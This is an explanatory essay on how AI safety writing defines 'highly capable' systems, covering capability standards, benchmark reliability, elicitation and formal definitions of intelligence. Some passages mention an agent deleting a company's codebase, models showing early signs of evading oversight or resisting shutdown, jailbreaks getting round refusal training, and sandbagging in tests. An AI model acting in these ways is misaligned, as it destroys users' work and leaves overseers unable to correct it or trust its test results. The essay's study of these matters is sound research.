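# What "highly capable" AI means, and how the case for AI safety concern depends on it

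## What do AI safety writers mean by "highly capable", and which two assumptions rest on it?

AI safety studies how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Most current work concerns general-purpose AI, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The most serious concerns are about systems that researchers describe as "highly capable". Technical papers, company policies and government documents use the phrase, usually without defining it.

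A model is the program at the core of such a system: a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly so that the outputs score better on some objective. An agent is a system that plans and acts on its own to finish a complex task. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of one that controls a computer. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Alignment concerns a system's goals rather than its skill. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) counts a system as aligned with its developers if it "robustly pursues the objectives that its developers intend".

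A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it tends to do it. Some safety researchers prefer "capable" to "intelligent" because "intelligence" leads to arguments about consciousness and real understanding, and a system with neither could still be dangerous. The word "capable" avoids those arguments but leaves open what the system must be able to do, and how well.

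Two overlapping forum posts from about 2022 complained that AI safety researchers worry about highly capable systems, but that it's hard to find out what they mean by the phrase. The complaint still applies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises the standard view as being that "highly capable AIs with misaligned goals could lead to catastrophic or existential risks", without explaining the term there. A footnote in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* says it is disputed whether anyone can make safety measures sufficient for "highly capable systems", but it's hard to take a position on this without knowing which systems count. Both papers focus on other questions and rely on older literature at these points.

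### The demand assumption and the danger assumption

In both posts, the worry about highly capable AI depends on two assumptions. The demand assumption is that people want it enough to build it. The danger assumption is that it can do more damage than less capable AI. The posts word these assumptions differently, and the differences matter more than they seem to.

According to the blunter post, "people want highly capable AI systems" and will put a lot of time and money into getting them. The more guarded post argues that such systems could be very useful, so "if they can be built they probably will be". The first claim covers only desire and effort, which don't guarantee success. People put enormous effort into turning lead into gold, for example, and failed. The second claim is a forecast about what will exist, but it applies only if the systems can be built. To conclude that these systems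 are coming, one has to show that people want them, will fund them and can build them.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's long statement of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat feasibility as a separate assumption. They see no "fundamental blockers that limit AI systems to human-level capabilities" under the current way of building AI, and they find it plausible that powerful systems will arrive by 2030. This is a judgement about engineering, so even good evidence about what customers want couldn't establish it.

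A "capable" system, meaning one that is good at achieving goals, is "useful" to a buyer only if the buyer can direct it at their own goals. The posts therefore propose measuring "effectiveness", which is roughly intelligence that a person can direct.

AI safety writers describe the danger bluntly when they say that highly capable systems "can be more destructive than less capable systems", and more cautiously when they say that these systems "raise much more serious safety concerns".

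The blunt version is almost impossible to deny because of the word "can". Read literally, it is true if one highly capable system could, in some situation, do more damage than some weaker system. Trucks can be more destructive than bicycles in the same sense, but very little follows about any particular truck. The guarded version sounds firmer because it drops "can" and adds "much", but it is about concern rather than damage. Concern can rise because the likely damage is greater, or just because researchers understand the system less well.

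Most safety writers seem to mean that the worst thing a highly capable system could do is worse than the worst thing a less capable system could do. This might be false, but it is a weaker claim than saying that replacing a less capable system with a more capable one raises the expected harm on an ordinary day. For some kinds of harm, the more capable system is likely to do less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a case from July 2025 in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase. If the agent didn't understand the consequences, this was what Shah and colleagues call a mistake, and one of the four remedies they list for mistakes is to make the AI more capable.

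### Three standards for "highly capable"

AI safety writers use "highly capable" in roughly three ways, depending on whether they are comparing the system with people, with other models, or with some level of harm.

Writers who compare AI with people usually call their standard artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they don't always use the words "highly capable". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected AGI definitions going back to 1997, including the one in OpenAI's 2018 charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shah and colleagues plan for a system at or above "the 99th percentile of skilled adults" on a wide range of non-physical tasks. *A Definition of AGI* compares AI with "a well-educated adult". These standards are far apart, since a system could equal a well-educated adult at everything and still do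 worse than skilled specialists in nearly every field.

Policy documents often describe a model's capability by comparing it with other models. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), a British government paper, uses the government's definition of "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues (2026) note that the safety commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul use nearly the same words. They also describe several rival views, including one that dismisses "frontier AI" as hype, and conclude that the term has no agreed definition.

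Ravindran and colleagues point out that a standard of this kind makes the frontier a moving boundary. The boundary moves quickly. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) names GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B as models at or near the frontier in August 2024. About two years later, OpenAI was checking mathematical proofs with GPT-6 Astra. By then GPT-4o no longer counted as highly capable under this standard, even though it hadn't become any worse.

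The remaining group of writers has harm in mind. Another definition that Ravindran and colleagues quote covers highly capable models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Companies grade models in a similar spirit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's policy, under which a deeper assessment shows "whether this capability is at a low, medium, high, or critical risk level". "High" there is an amount of risk. It doesn't report how well the model did against people or against other models. (The thresholds that laws and companies have actually adopted are a longer story.)

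The British definition, however, uses "highly capable" to define "frontier AI" without defining the phrase itself, so the reader has to guess whether matching the most advanced models makes a model highly capable or is an extra condition. The harm-based definition has the same problem. If "highly capable" meant "able to cause severe harm", the rest of the sentence would be redundant, so the phrase presumably means something else, which the definition doesn't specify. The 2025 standards profile mixes these ideas. It describes a frontier model as "cutting-edge, state-of-the-art, or highly capable" and adds that such models "may" also have capabilities that pose severe risks.

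The difference between the standards matters because they pick out different systems. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model when it came out in August 2025, so it met the best-current-models standard about as clearly as any model could. But it fell far short of the human standard. *A Definition of AGI*, which adapts human psychological tests to score AI systems across ten areas of cognition, gave it 57% and identified long-term memory storage as a particular weakness of models at the time.

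A model could also meet a harm standard without meeting a human-performance standard. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work and at writing experimental protocols in chemistry and biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. The testing didn't show that the models would give such help, so they may or may not have met a harm standard. But the companies took the possibility seriously even though, according to the same report, these systems still struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work.

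The 2026 Singapore Consensus imagines a future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver. It judges that the risk of losing control of the car would be negligible, because the car can't do much besides drive.

Readers can easily confuse the ordinary meaning of "highly capable" with its meaning in policy documents. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, says that current systems may show early signs of evading oversight or resisting shutdown but "are not yet highly capable". Here the phrase almost certainly means "not yet very good at escaping human control". Those current systems included the most advanced models of early 2026, which automatically counted as highly capable under the British government's definition.

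The human standard is hard to apply too, because of the word "most". Ravindran and colleagues describe how around 10,000 coordinated agents at OpenAI took about 88 hours to resolve a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the mathematics of fluids. No person had done this before, but it adds only one to a count of tasks. Anyone applying the standard has to decide whether to count tasks or weight them, and whether they are testing one model or 10,000 copies working together.

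### The argument in three lines

Put together, the two assumptions give a short argument. Let C stand for whatever property "highly capable" names.

1. People will build systems with property C.
2. Systems with property C can do great harm.
3. So people will build systems that can do great harm.

The argument is valid on two conditions. One is that line 2 covers every system with C, or at least the sort that people are likely to build. If the "can" in line 2 means only that some systems with C would be able to do great harm, the danger assumption is easy to accept, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the systems people build might be ones that couldn't.

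The other condition is that C must be the same property in both lines. Suppose line 1 is true because companies will build cars that drive better than any person, and line 2 is true because a system able to plan, deceive and act in many different settings could do great harm. Both lines are then true, but they are about different properties, so they can't be combined to support a conclusion. People dispute whether the usual case for concern makes this mistake, but it is easy to make when both lines use the words "highly capable" and nobody has defined them.

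The strength of the argument depends on which standard replaces C. If C means the ability to cause severe harm, line 2 is true by definition, and line 1 already states the conclusion that people will build systems that can do great harm. The argument then gives no reason to believe that conclusion, though there may be a reason outside it. In 2025, some companies released models without being able to rule out that they could help with biological weapons, which is some evidence that developers will at least accept the risk of such an ability while pursuing other things.

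If C means matching the best current models, line 1 is close to trivial, because some model is always the best and rival developers will try to match it. All the difficulty is then in line 2, whose meaning depends on the date. In August 2024 it is a claim about GPT-4o, but in late 2026 it is a claim about the models of that time, and someone could reasonably reject the first claim and accept the second.

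If C is human performance, neither line is true by definition. Line 1 is a forecast that developers will reach a certain level across most work. Line 2 is a claim that any system at that level could do great harm, but real systems have uneven abilities, so one might beat people at most tasks and still lack the few abilities that a catastrophe requires. Since either line could be false, this version of the argument is informative if it's right. Most people in the field probably have this version in mind, so it is a little odd that the policy definitions containing the words "highly capable" mostly use the other standards.

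Even a sound version of the argument shows only that a system can do great harm. To show that it will, the argument also needs either a person who wants to misuse the system or a system that acts against its developers' intentions. Shah and colleagues treat these as separate problems with separate remedies. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* similarly distinguishes a system's capabilities from its propensities, meaning whether it would use those capabilities to undermine human control. It concentrates on capabilities and sets aside any guardrails a developer might add.

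## What does it take for a model to have a capability at all?

The distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do is only useful if "can" has a definite meaning. AI researchers often publish claims that a model can do something, usually based on a benchmark score, but they rarely explain what would make such a claim true. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, proposes an answer adapted from an old debate about what it means for a person to be able to do something.

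Harding and Sharadin's main example is the large language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot. It takes in text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a score for every token that could come next. They count only this calculation as the model. They treat everything around it as "background conditions", including the wording of the prompt, the rule for picking a token from the scores, any hidden instructions the company adds and any filter on the output. They admit that this line is mostly a convention, but they need one because the same model can do much better or worse when the conditions change.

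### Success, failure and coincidence

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can add two-digit numbers. The crudest test is to ask for one sum, say 23 + 34, and conclude that the model can add if it outputs 57 and can't otherwise.

One success isn't enough to show that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and "57" is one of them, its first token will correctly answer 25 + 32 about once in 50,000 tries. By luck, UNIFORM could output any text that its vocabulary can spell, including a proof of a famous theorem, but nobody would say that it can prove theorems. A model that can add has to get a range of sums right reliably.

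One failure isn't enough to show inability either. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying skill, from performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. A person who can tell Ming vases from forgeries will make mistakes in a badly lit room without losing the skill. A bad prompt can likewise make a language model fail at something it can do. The same model often scores higher when the prompt includes a few solved examples or asks for step-by-step working, and "jailbreak" prompts can get it to answer questions that it would normally refuse. Harding and Sharadin also cite researchers who significantly raised scores on a set of abstract puzzles just by changing how they split the text into tokens.

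So far, this suggests that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some background conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning use roughly this definition. They reject it because reliable success can be a coincidence. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model outputs 57. The answer is correct, but the model has only repeated a number. A tester who put the right total into every prompt this way could get a perfect score on a thousand sums from a model that can't add.

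This also happens by accident. BERT, an early language model, did well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but researchers found that much of its success came from crude shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. It did worse on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. Other researchers found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of cause-and-effect problems that they might otherwise have used to test its reasoning.

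### A test for "trying"

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. A model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. They call producing such output "trying", but a model doesn't need intentions or a will to try in this sense. It only has to be doing X, well or badly, rather than something else that happens to look like X.

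Their test for trying is whether the output changes when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. For the plain question "What is 23 + 34?", a tester might replace 23 with 24, which should change the answer, and then reword the original question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", which shouldn't. The model that was told to output 57 fails because it still outputs 57 when 23 becomes 24. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 might also produce 57, but it fails too, because its answer would probably change when the tester wrote "plus" instead of "+".

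A change that "matters" must alter the right answer. If 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 33, a model that adds perfectly will output 57 again. The test also allows for a model that tries to add and fails. If a model outputs 58 for 23 + 34, however the question is worded, and 59 for 24 + 34, it is probably adding incorrectly.

The full evaluation has five steps, which for addition might go like this:

1. Decide what counts as the task and as success, and generate many questions. Here the questions could be 1,000 random pairs of two-digit numbers, with the correct total as the only acceptable answer.
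2. Choose several sets of background conditions, such as a bare question, a question that follows five solved sums, and a question with a request to show the working. Carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Run every question through the model and record the outputs.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, to every output. Throw away the outputs that fail it.
5. Look at the outputs that remain. If the model reliably gets the right answer under at least one set of conditions, it can add. If there is no such set, it can't.

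Step 4 can make a large difference. If, under the best conditions, a model refuses 400 of the 1,000 sums and answers 594 of the other 600 correctly, an ordinary benchmark would score it at 59%. But it succeeded on 99% of its attempts, so on this analysis it can add. The step can also make a model look better than the evidence justifies. A model that refused 990 sums and got the other ten right would have a perfect record. Harding and Sharadin accept this and recommend caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

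A customer who needs 1,000 sums done cares about the 59%, but someone worried about misuse has more reason to care about the 99%, because companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly makes a model less likely to attempt a task, without making it worse at the task when it does. As evidence, they point out that jailbreak prompts get around the training and that a little further training can undo it. Similarly, if a perfect output filter blocked all hate speech, the product as a whole couldn't produce any, but the model inside it still could.

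The analysis has limits, most of which Harding and Sharadin acknowledge. Behaviour can never completely settle what best explains an output, because two processes could give the same outputs under all conditions. No behavioural test could tell them apart, and researchers may have to look at the calculations inside the model. For some tasks, every change to the input is relevant, so a test has no harmless changes to make. Harding and Sharadin give translation and very specific tasks as examples. It can also be hard to say how much rewording is enough to rule out a memorised answer.

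Perfect refusal training is a harder case. Suppose a model would never attempt hate speech under any prompt, but would succeed if it tried. The definition seems to imply that the model can produce hate speech, although most people would probably say the training had removed the ability. One possible fix is to require a real chance that the model will make the attempt or do something else that would lead to success.

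These problems hardly matter for addition, but much more for a capability like deceiving people, where it's difficult to say which details of a situation are irrelevant.

### How reliable does success have to be?

Harding and Sharadin don't set a number for "reliably" because the right number depends on the capability. For harmful capabilities, such as producing hate speech, they say people may be concerned if the model does it in even one situation.

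*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability separately for each problem, using the probability that one attempt succeeds. A model is capable of solving a problem if this probability is at least 12.5%, and incapable if it is below about 2.3%. Anything in between counts as transitional. The higher threshold assumes a budget of eight attempts, which would produce one correct answer on average. The lower one comes from a statistical rule of thumb that if 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3/128.

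This standard is generous. A model with a success rate of exactly 12.5% will fail all eight attempts about a third of the time (0.875⁸ ≈ 0.34). That may be fine when answers are easy to check, but the standard would be too low for surgery, where one failure can seriously harm a patient.

Wang and colleagues apply these thresholds to a dispute about reinforcement learning, which here means training that rewards a model for correct answers. Researchers disagree about whether it gives models new capabilities or only brings out those they already had. Suppose a problem has five independent steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. By these thresholds, the model is capable of each step but not of the whole problem, which it solves only 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of the time. If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem about 17% of the time and now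 counts as capable of it.

In experiments with artificial algebra problems, Wang and colleagues trained models only on single operations and tested them on chains of two to five. Success rates on the chains closely followed the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. They conclude that training can create new capabilities this way. But with a success-rate threshold of 0.1%, the model in the five-step example already had the capability before training, and with a threshold of 50% it still doesn't have it. The dispute is therefore at least partly about where to set the threshold.

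Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead say that a model has a capability if its average score over many questions and prompts is high enough and stays high when the wording changes slightly. This definition can give a different result from Harding and Sharadin's analysis. If a model adds perfectly under one prompt in ten and never adds under the others, it can add according to Harding and Sharadin, but its average score is only 10%.

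Balasubramanian and colleagues call a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need training to get it. Steering means changing the numbers inside a model while it runs. When they added a pattern from a larger model's internal activity to a smaller model, the smaller model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1% without any training.

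The claim "this model can add" is true or false only once the speaker has said what counts as adding, under which conditions the model must do it, and how often it must succeed.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) also ties capability to "a stated evaluation protocol", but treats capability as clearly observable with benchmarks. That is too optimistic if Harding and Sharadin are right, since a model might have memorised the benchmark.

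The required success rate matters most for long tasks, because an agent that usually gets each step right can still fail the whole task most of the time. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). At 99% per step, this rises to about 82%. To finish the whole task 95% of the time, the agent needs to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Real steps aren't fully independent, and an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than these figures.

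Some measures of capability specify a success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how long a task can be, in human expert time, for METR to predict that an agent will complete it with a given reliability. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdo (2025) quoted METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

The shorter figure may be especially sensitive to the chosen success rate. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Within that range, a small change in the required success rate could change the time horizon greatly.

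Reliability is still a problem on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture with no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some drop was inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time will answer four independent questions correctly only 89% of the time.

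Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for weak spots. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the results can't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general. They do show that whether these models can do elementary tasks depends on the standard. The five best models got a perfect score when one success in four tries was enough.

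### How much elicitation changes the result

Researchers use "elicitation" to mean the prompts, tools and training that bring out what a model can do in a test. Recent experiments show that elicitation can change a model's score a lot, though not on every benchmark.

At AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six leading models much larger token budgets than usual. A token budget limits how much text a model can process and produce while it works on a task. They compared the results with what the models achieved within the usual budgets:

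| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
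| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and both of the large gains have a spread of more than 10 points. The usual budgets on the two software benchmarks were already large, so the small gains there are less surprising. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may miss more and more of what they can do.

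McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit up to 999 answers and gave credit if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing multiple answers raised scores by about 9 points without feedback, and by about 25 points when the models were told after each answer whether it was right.

Whether the extra points count as capability depends on what the model is used for. Someone asking a hard question usually can't tell which of many answers is right. But someone trying to break into a computer quickly finds out whether an attempt has worked, so the higher score may be more relevant for that purpose.

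What a model can do also depends on the software around it. A scaffold is a program that organises the model's work, for example by asking it to make a plan before it uses any tools. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models with three scaffolds on a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, such as searching the web and reading files. On the harder tasks, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. One scaffold also had somewhat different tools, so the comparison isn't fully controlled.

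Starace predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. The results didn't support this, and on the harder tasks the most capable Claude model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds. This dependence may therefore not go away as models improve.

A low score sometimes reflects little more than the format of the answers. *Augur* describes a system that rehearses decisions about products and policies, and its developers tested three models on the same 11 cases with two prompts.

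With the prompt used in the product, the models in *Augur* (2026) got six to eight of 11 cases right (54.5% to 72.7%). With a generic prompt, accuracy fell sharply because the models proposed actions that weren't among the five allowed answers. This shows that a prompt can sharply lower a score, though 11 cases are too few to tell how good the models' judgement is.

Comparisons between models may be more robust than the scores themselves. Starace cites a study of 33 scaffolds across eight benchmarks in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the models in roughly the same order. This helps the danger assumption, which compares more capable systems with less capable ones, but is less useful for judging whether a model has passed a fixed threshold. To compare models fairly, Harding and Sharadin recommend testing each one under the conditions that suit it best, even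 if the prompts differ, as long as the model is really trying to do the task.

A model may also do worse in a test than it could, a problem that *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) addresses. This makes it much harder to show that a model can't do something than to show that it can. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to establish a capability. To establish that a model lacks one, a tester would have to know that no conditions would bring it out, and nobody can try them all. Companies that want to rule out a dangerous capability can at best search hard for it and report how thorough the search was.

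## Can capability be defined as the ability to achieve goals?

A model could have thousands of capabilities as small as adding two-digit numbers without anyone calling it highly capable, because the phrase suggests something more general. The best-known definition of this general property comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which summarises psychologists' definitions of human intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. This ability is what Legg and Hutter call intelligence, and they consider consciousness and understanding relevant only if these change how well the agent performs.

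An environment is whatever the agent acts on. It sends back observations and a reward, which is a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

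### The formula

Legg and Hutter turn the informal definition into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which they treat as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, based on everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
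- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. The program has to run on some particular computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

Each extra bit of description halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter justify favouring the simple ones with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58.

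Suppose there are only two environments, a maze with a description length of 2 bits and a card game with a description length of 5 bits. Their weights are 2⁻² = 0.25 and 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the maze and 0.1 in the card game, and agent B's is 0.1 in the maze and 0.9 in the card game.

- A scores 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.031 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23.
- B scores 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.031 × 0.9 ≈ 0.05.

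Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, is an extreme version of B. It does very well in one fairly complex environment and fails almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that it would score lower than a crude learner that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward before. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is at the top of the scale. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with the evidence so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

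### Changing the reference machine

A program's length can depend on the machine that runs it. If a different reference machine needed 5 bits to describe the maze and 2 to describe the card game, A would score 0.05 and B 0.23, reversing their ranking even though neither agent had changed.

Legg and Hutter point out that the choice of machine can change description lengths by only a limited number of bits, because a program of fixed length can make one machine imitate another. That difference is small for descriptions that are millions of bits long, but each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits can change the weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the machine can change the ranking of agents, though they expect a switch between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

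Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how bad the problem can get in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe an environment in which the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with no reward ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. Every agent whose first action leads to heaven scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, regardless of anything else it can do.

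The same trick works against AIXI. Someone who knows AIXI's first action can make that action lead to hell, so that AIXI scores close to zero while other agents score close to 1. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any policy a computer can follow, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it almost the highest possible score. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The choice also affects how AIXI behaves, because AIXI uses the weights as its starting beliefs. If it begins with a strong enough belief that departing from some policy leads to hell, it will stick to that policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. It never finds out that the belief is false, because it would have to depart from the policy to do so. A pure predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees what happens next whatever it predicted, so a bad starting belief causes only a limited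 number of mistakes.

Leike and Hutter chose these machines to cause problems, and they call them unnatural. On most ordinary machines, a good general learner would probably still score higher than Deep Blue. But excluding the unnatural machines requires a definition of "natural", and nobody has managed to give one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by looking at how easily machines can simulate one another, but the stable probabilities he needed turned out not to exist. Requiring a short translation into some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone then has to choose the standard. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still notes that a bad choice of weights can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

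*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that intelligence involves making good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. If this objection is right, even a perfectly natural reference machine wouldn't fix the formula.

### Computability, cost and reward

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does something. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition rather than a test. They compare it with randomness, which mathematicians can define precisely even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. Legg and Veness later tried to build a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the score should in principle rise with more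 computing power and data, given the right algorithms. Even if this is right, no company can look up a model's score to decide whether it is too high.

The score also leaves out the resources needed to run the agent. Legg and Hutter did this on purpose, and call adding resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Pei Wang, another AI researcher, disagrees. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes his definition of intelligence as adapting to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

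Legg and Hutter's view fits the ordinary meaning of "intelligent" better, but the resources an agent needs matter for both assumptions behind AI safety concern. On their measure, an agent that needs a planet-sized computer gets the same score as an equally good one that runs on a phone, although people could buy and misuse only the second.

Another objection is that the reward comes from outside the agent. Each environment defines a goal, and the agent has to find out what earns reward and do it. Legg and Hutter admit that a separate goal system would be more accurate, but they treat it as part of the environment for simplicity. They couldn't let the agent set its own reward, because it could then give itself the maximum reward, making the score meaningless.

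As a result, the score measures how well an agent pursues goals that someone else supplies, and it could be misleading for an agent with goals of its own. Leike and Hutter observe that scoring extremely low is as hard as scoring extremely high, because minimising reward is the same as maximising it with the rewards reversed. The lowest-scoring agent would therefore be about as skilled as AIXI. An agent that ignored the reward and cleverly pursued something else could also score low.

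### What the definition implies for danger and demand

The informal definition supports the danger assumption almost directly. If a system can achieve many different goals in many environments, the goals presumably include some harmful ones, and the environments presumably include some where people are trying to stop it.

The formula gives weaker support. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so an agent could fail there completely with no noticeable effect on its score. If a human society takes at least that many bits to describe, a high score doesn't guarantee that the agent could achieve anything in one. Legg and Hutter would probably answer that an agent must be very adaptable to do well in most simple and moderately complex environments, and would therefore cope with complex ones too. That's plausible, but it is an extra claim about how agents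 generalise.

The danger assumption also implies that systems with higher scores are more dangerous than those with lower scores, which is doubtful at the low end of the scale. A program that could only design viruses would score very low for the same reason as Deep Blue, yet it might be much more destructive than a crude general learner that scored higher.

The definition helps explain demand for a system only if the goals it achieves are the user's. Legg and Hutter write that a high-scoring agent would have "many potential uses", but this assumes that the buyer controls the reward. The score doesn't measure whether buyers could control such an agent.

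Even if a measure of capability uses the right goals, a buyer might prefer a system that scores lower. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no particular knowledge of Earth. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but that wouldn't matter to a passenger. Similarly, IBM built Deep Blue to win at chess even though it was useless at everything else.

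### Chollet's alternative: learning efficiently

If every possible problem counts equally, all problem-solving methods perform equally well on average (the No Free Lunch theorem), so any measure that ranks agents has to favour some problems over others. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that researchers should favour the tasks that matter to people and admit that this is a choice. He rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt at a universal scale because human intelligence is itself specialised. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they do worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest.

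Chollet also denies that skill is the thing to measure. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like at a task by building in knowledge or adding training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to do so, which is evidence that they could learn other things. A chess program's skill isn't evidence of this. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, each task contributes

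value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A task's value is how much the evaluator cares about it. Generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1, is the share of the solution that neither training nor the system's starting knowledge supplies. Priors are the share of the solution that the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training.

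Suppose two systems with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and that value and skill are both set to 1. A system that needs 0.3 of experience scores 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25, while one that needs 0.9 scores 0.5 ÷ 1.0 = 0.5. By Chollet's measure, the first is two and a half times as intelligent, even though both are equally skilled. These numbers are invented, and nobody could calculate real ones exactly, because Chollet defines his quantities by the lengths of shortest programs.

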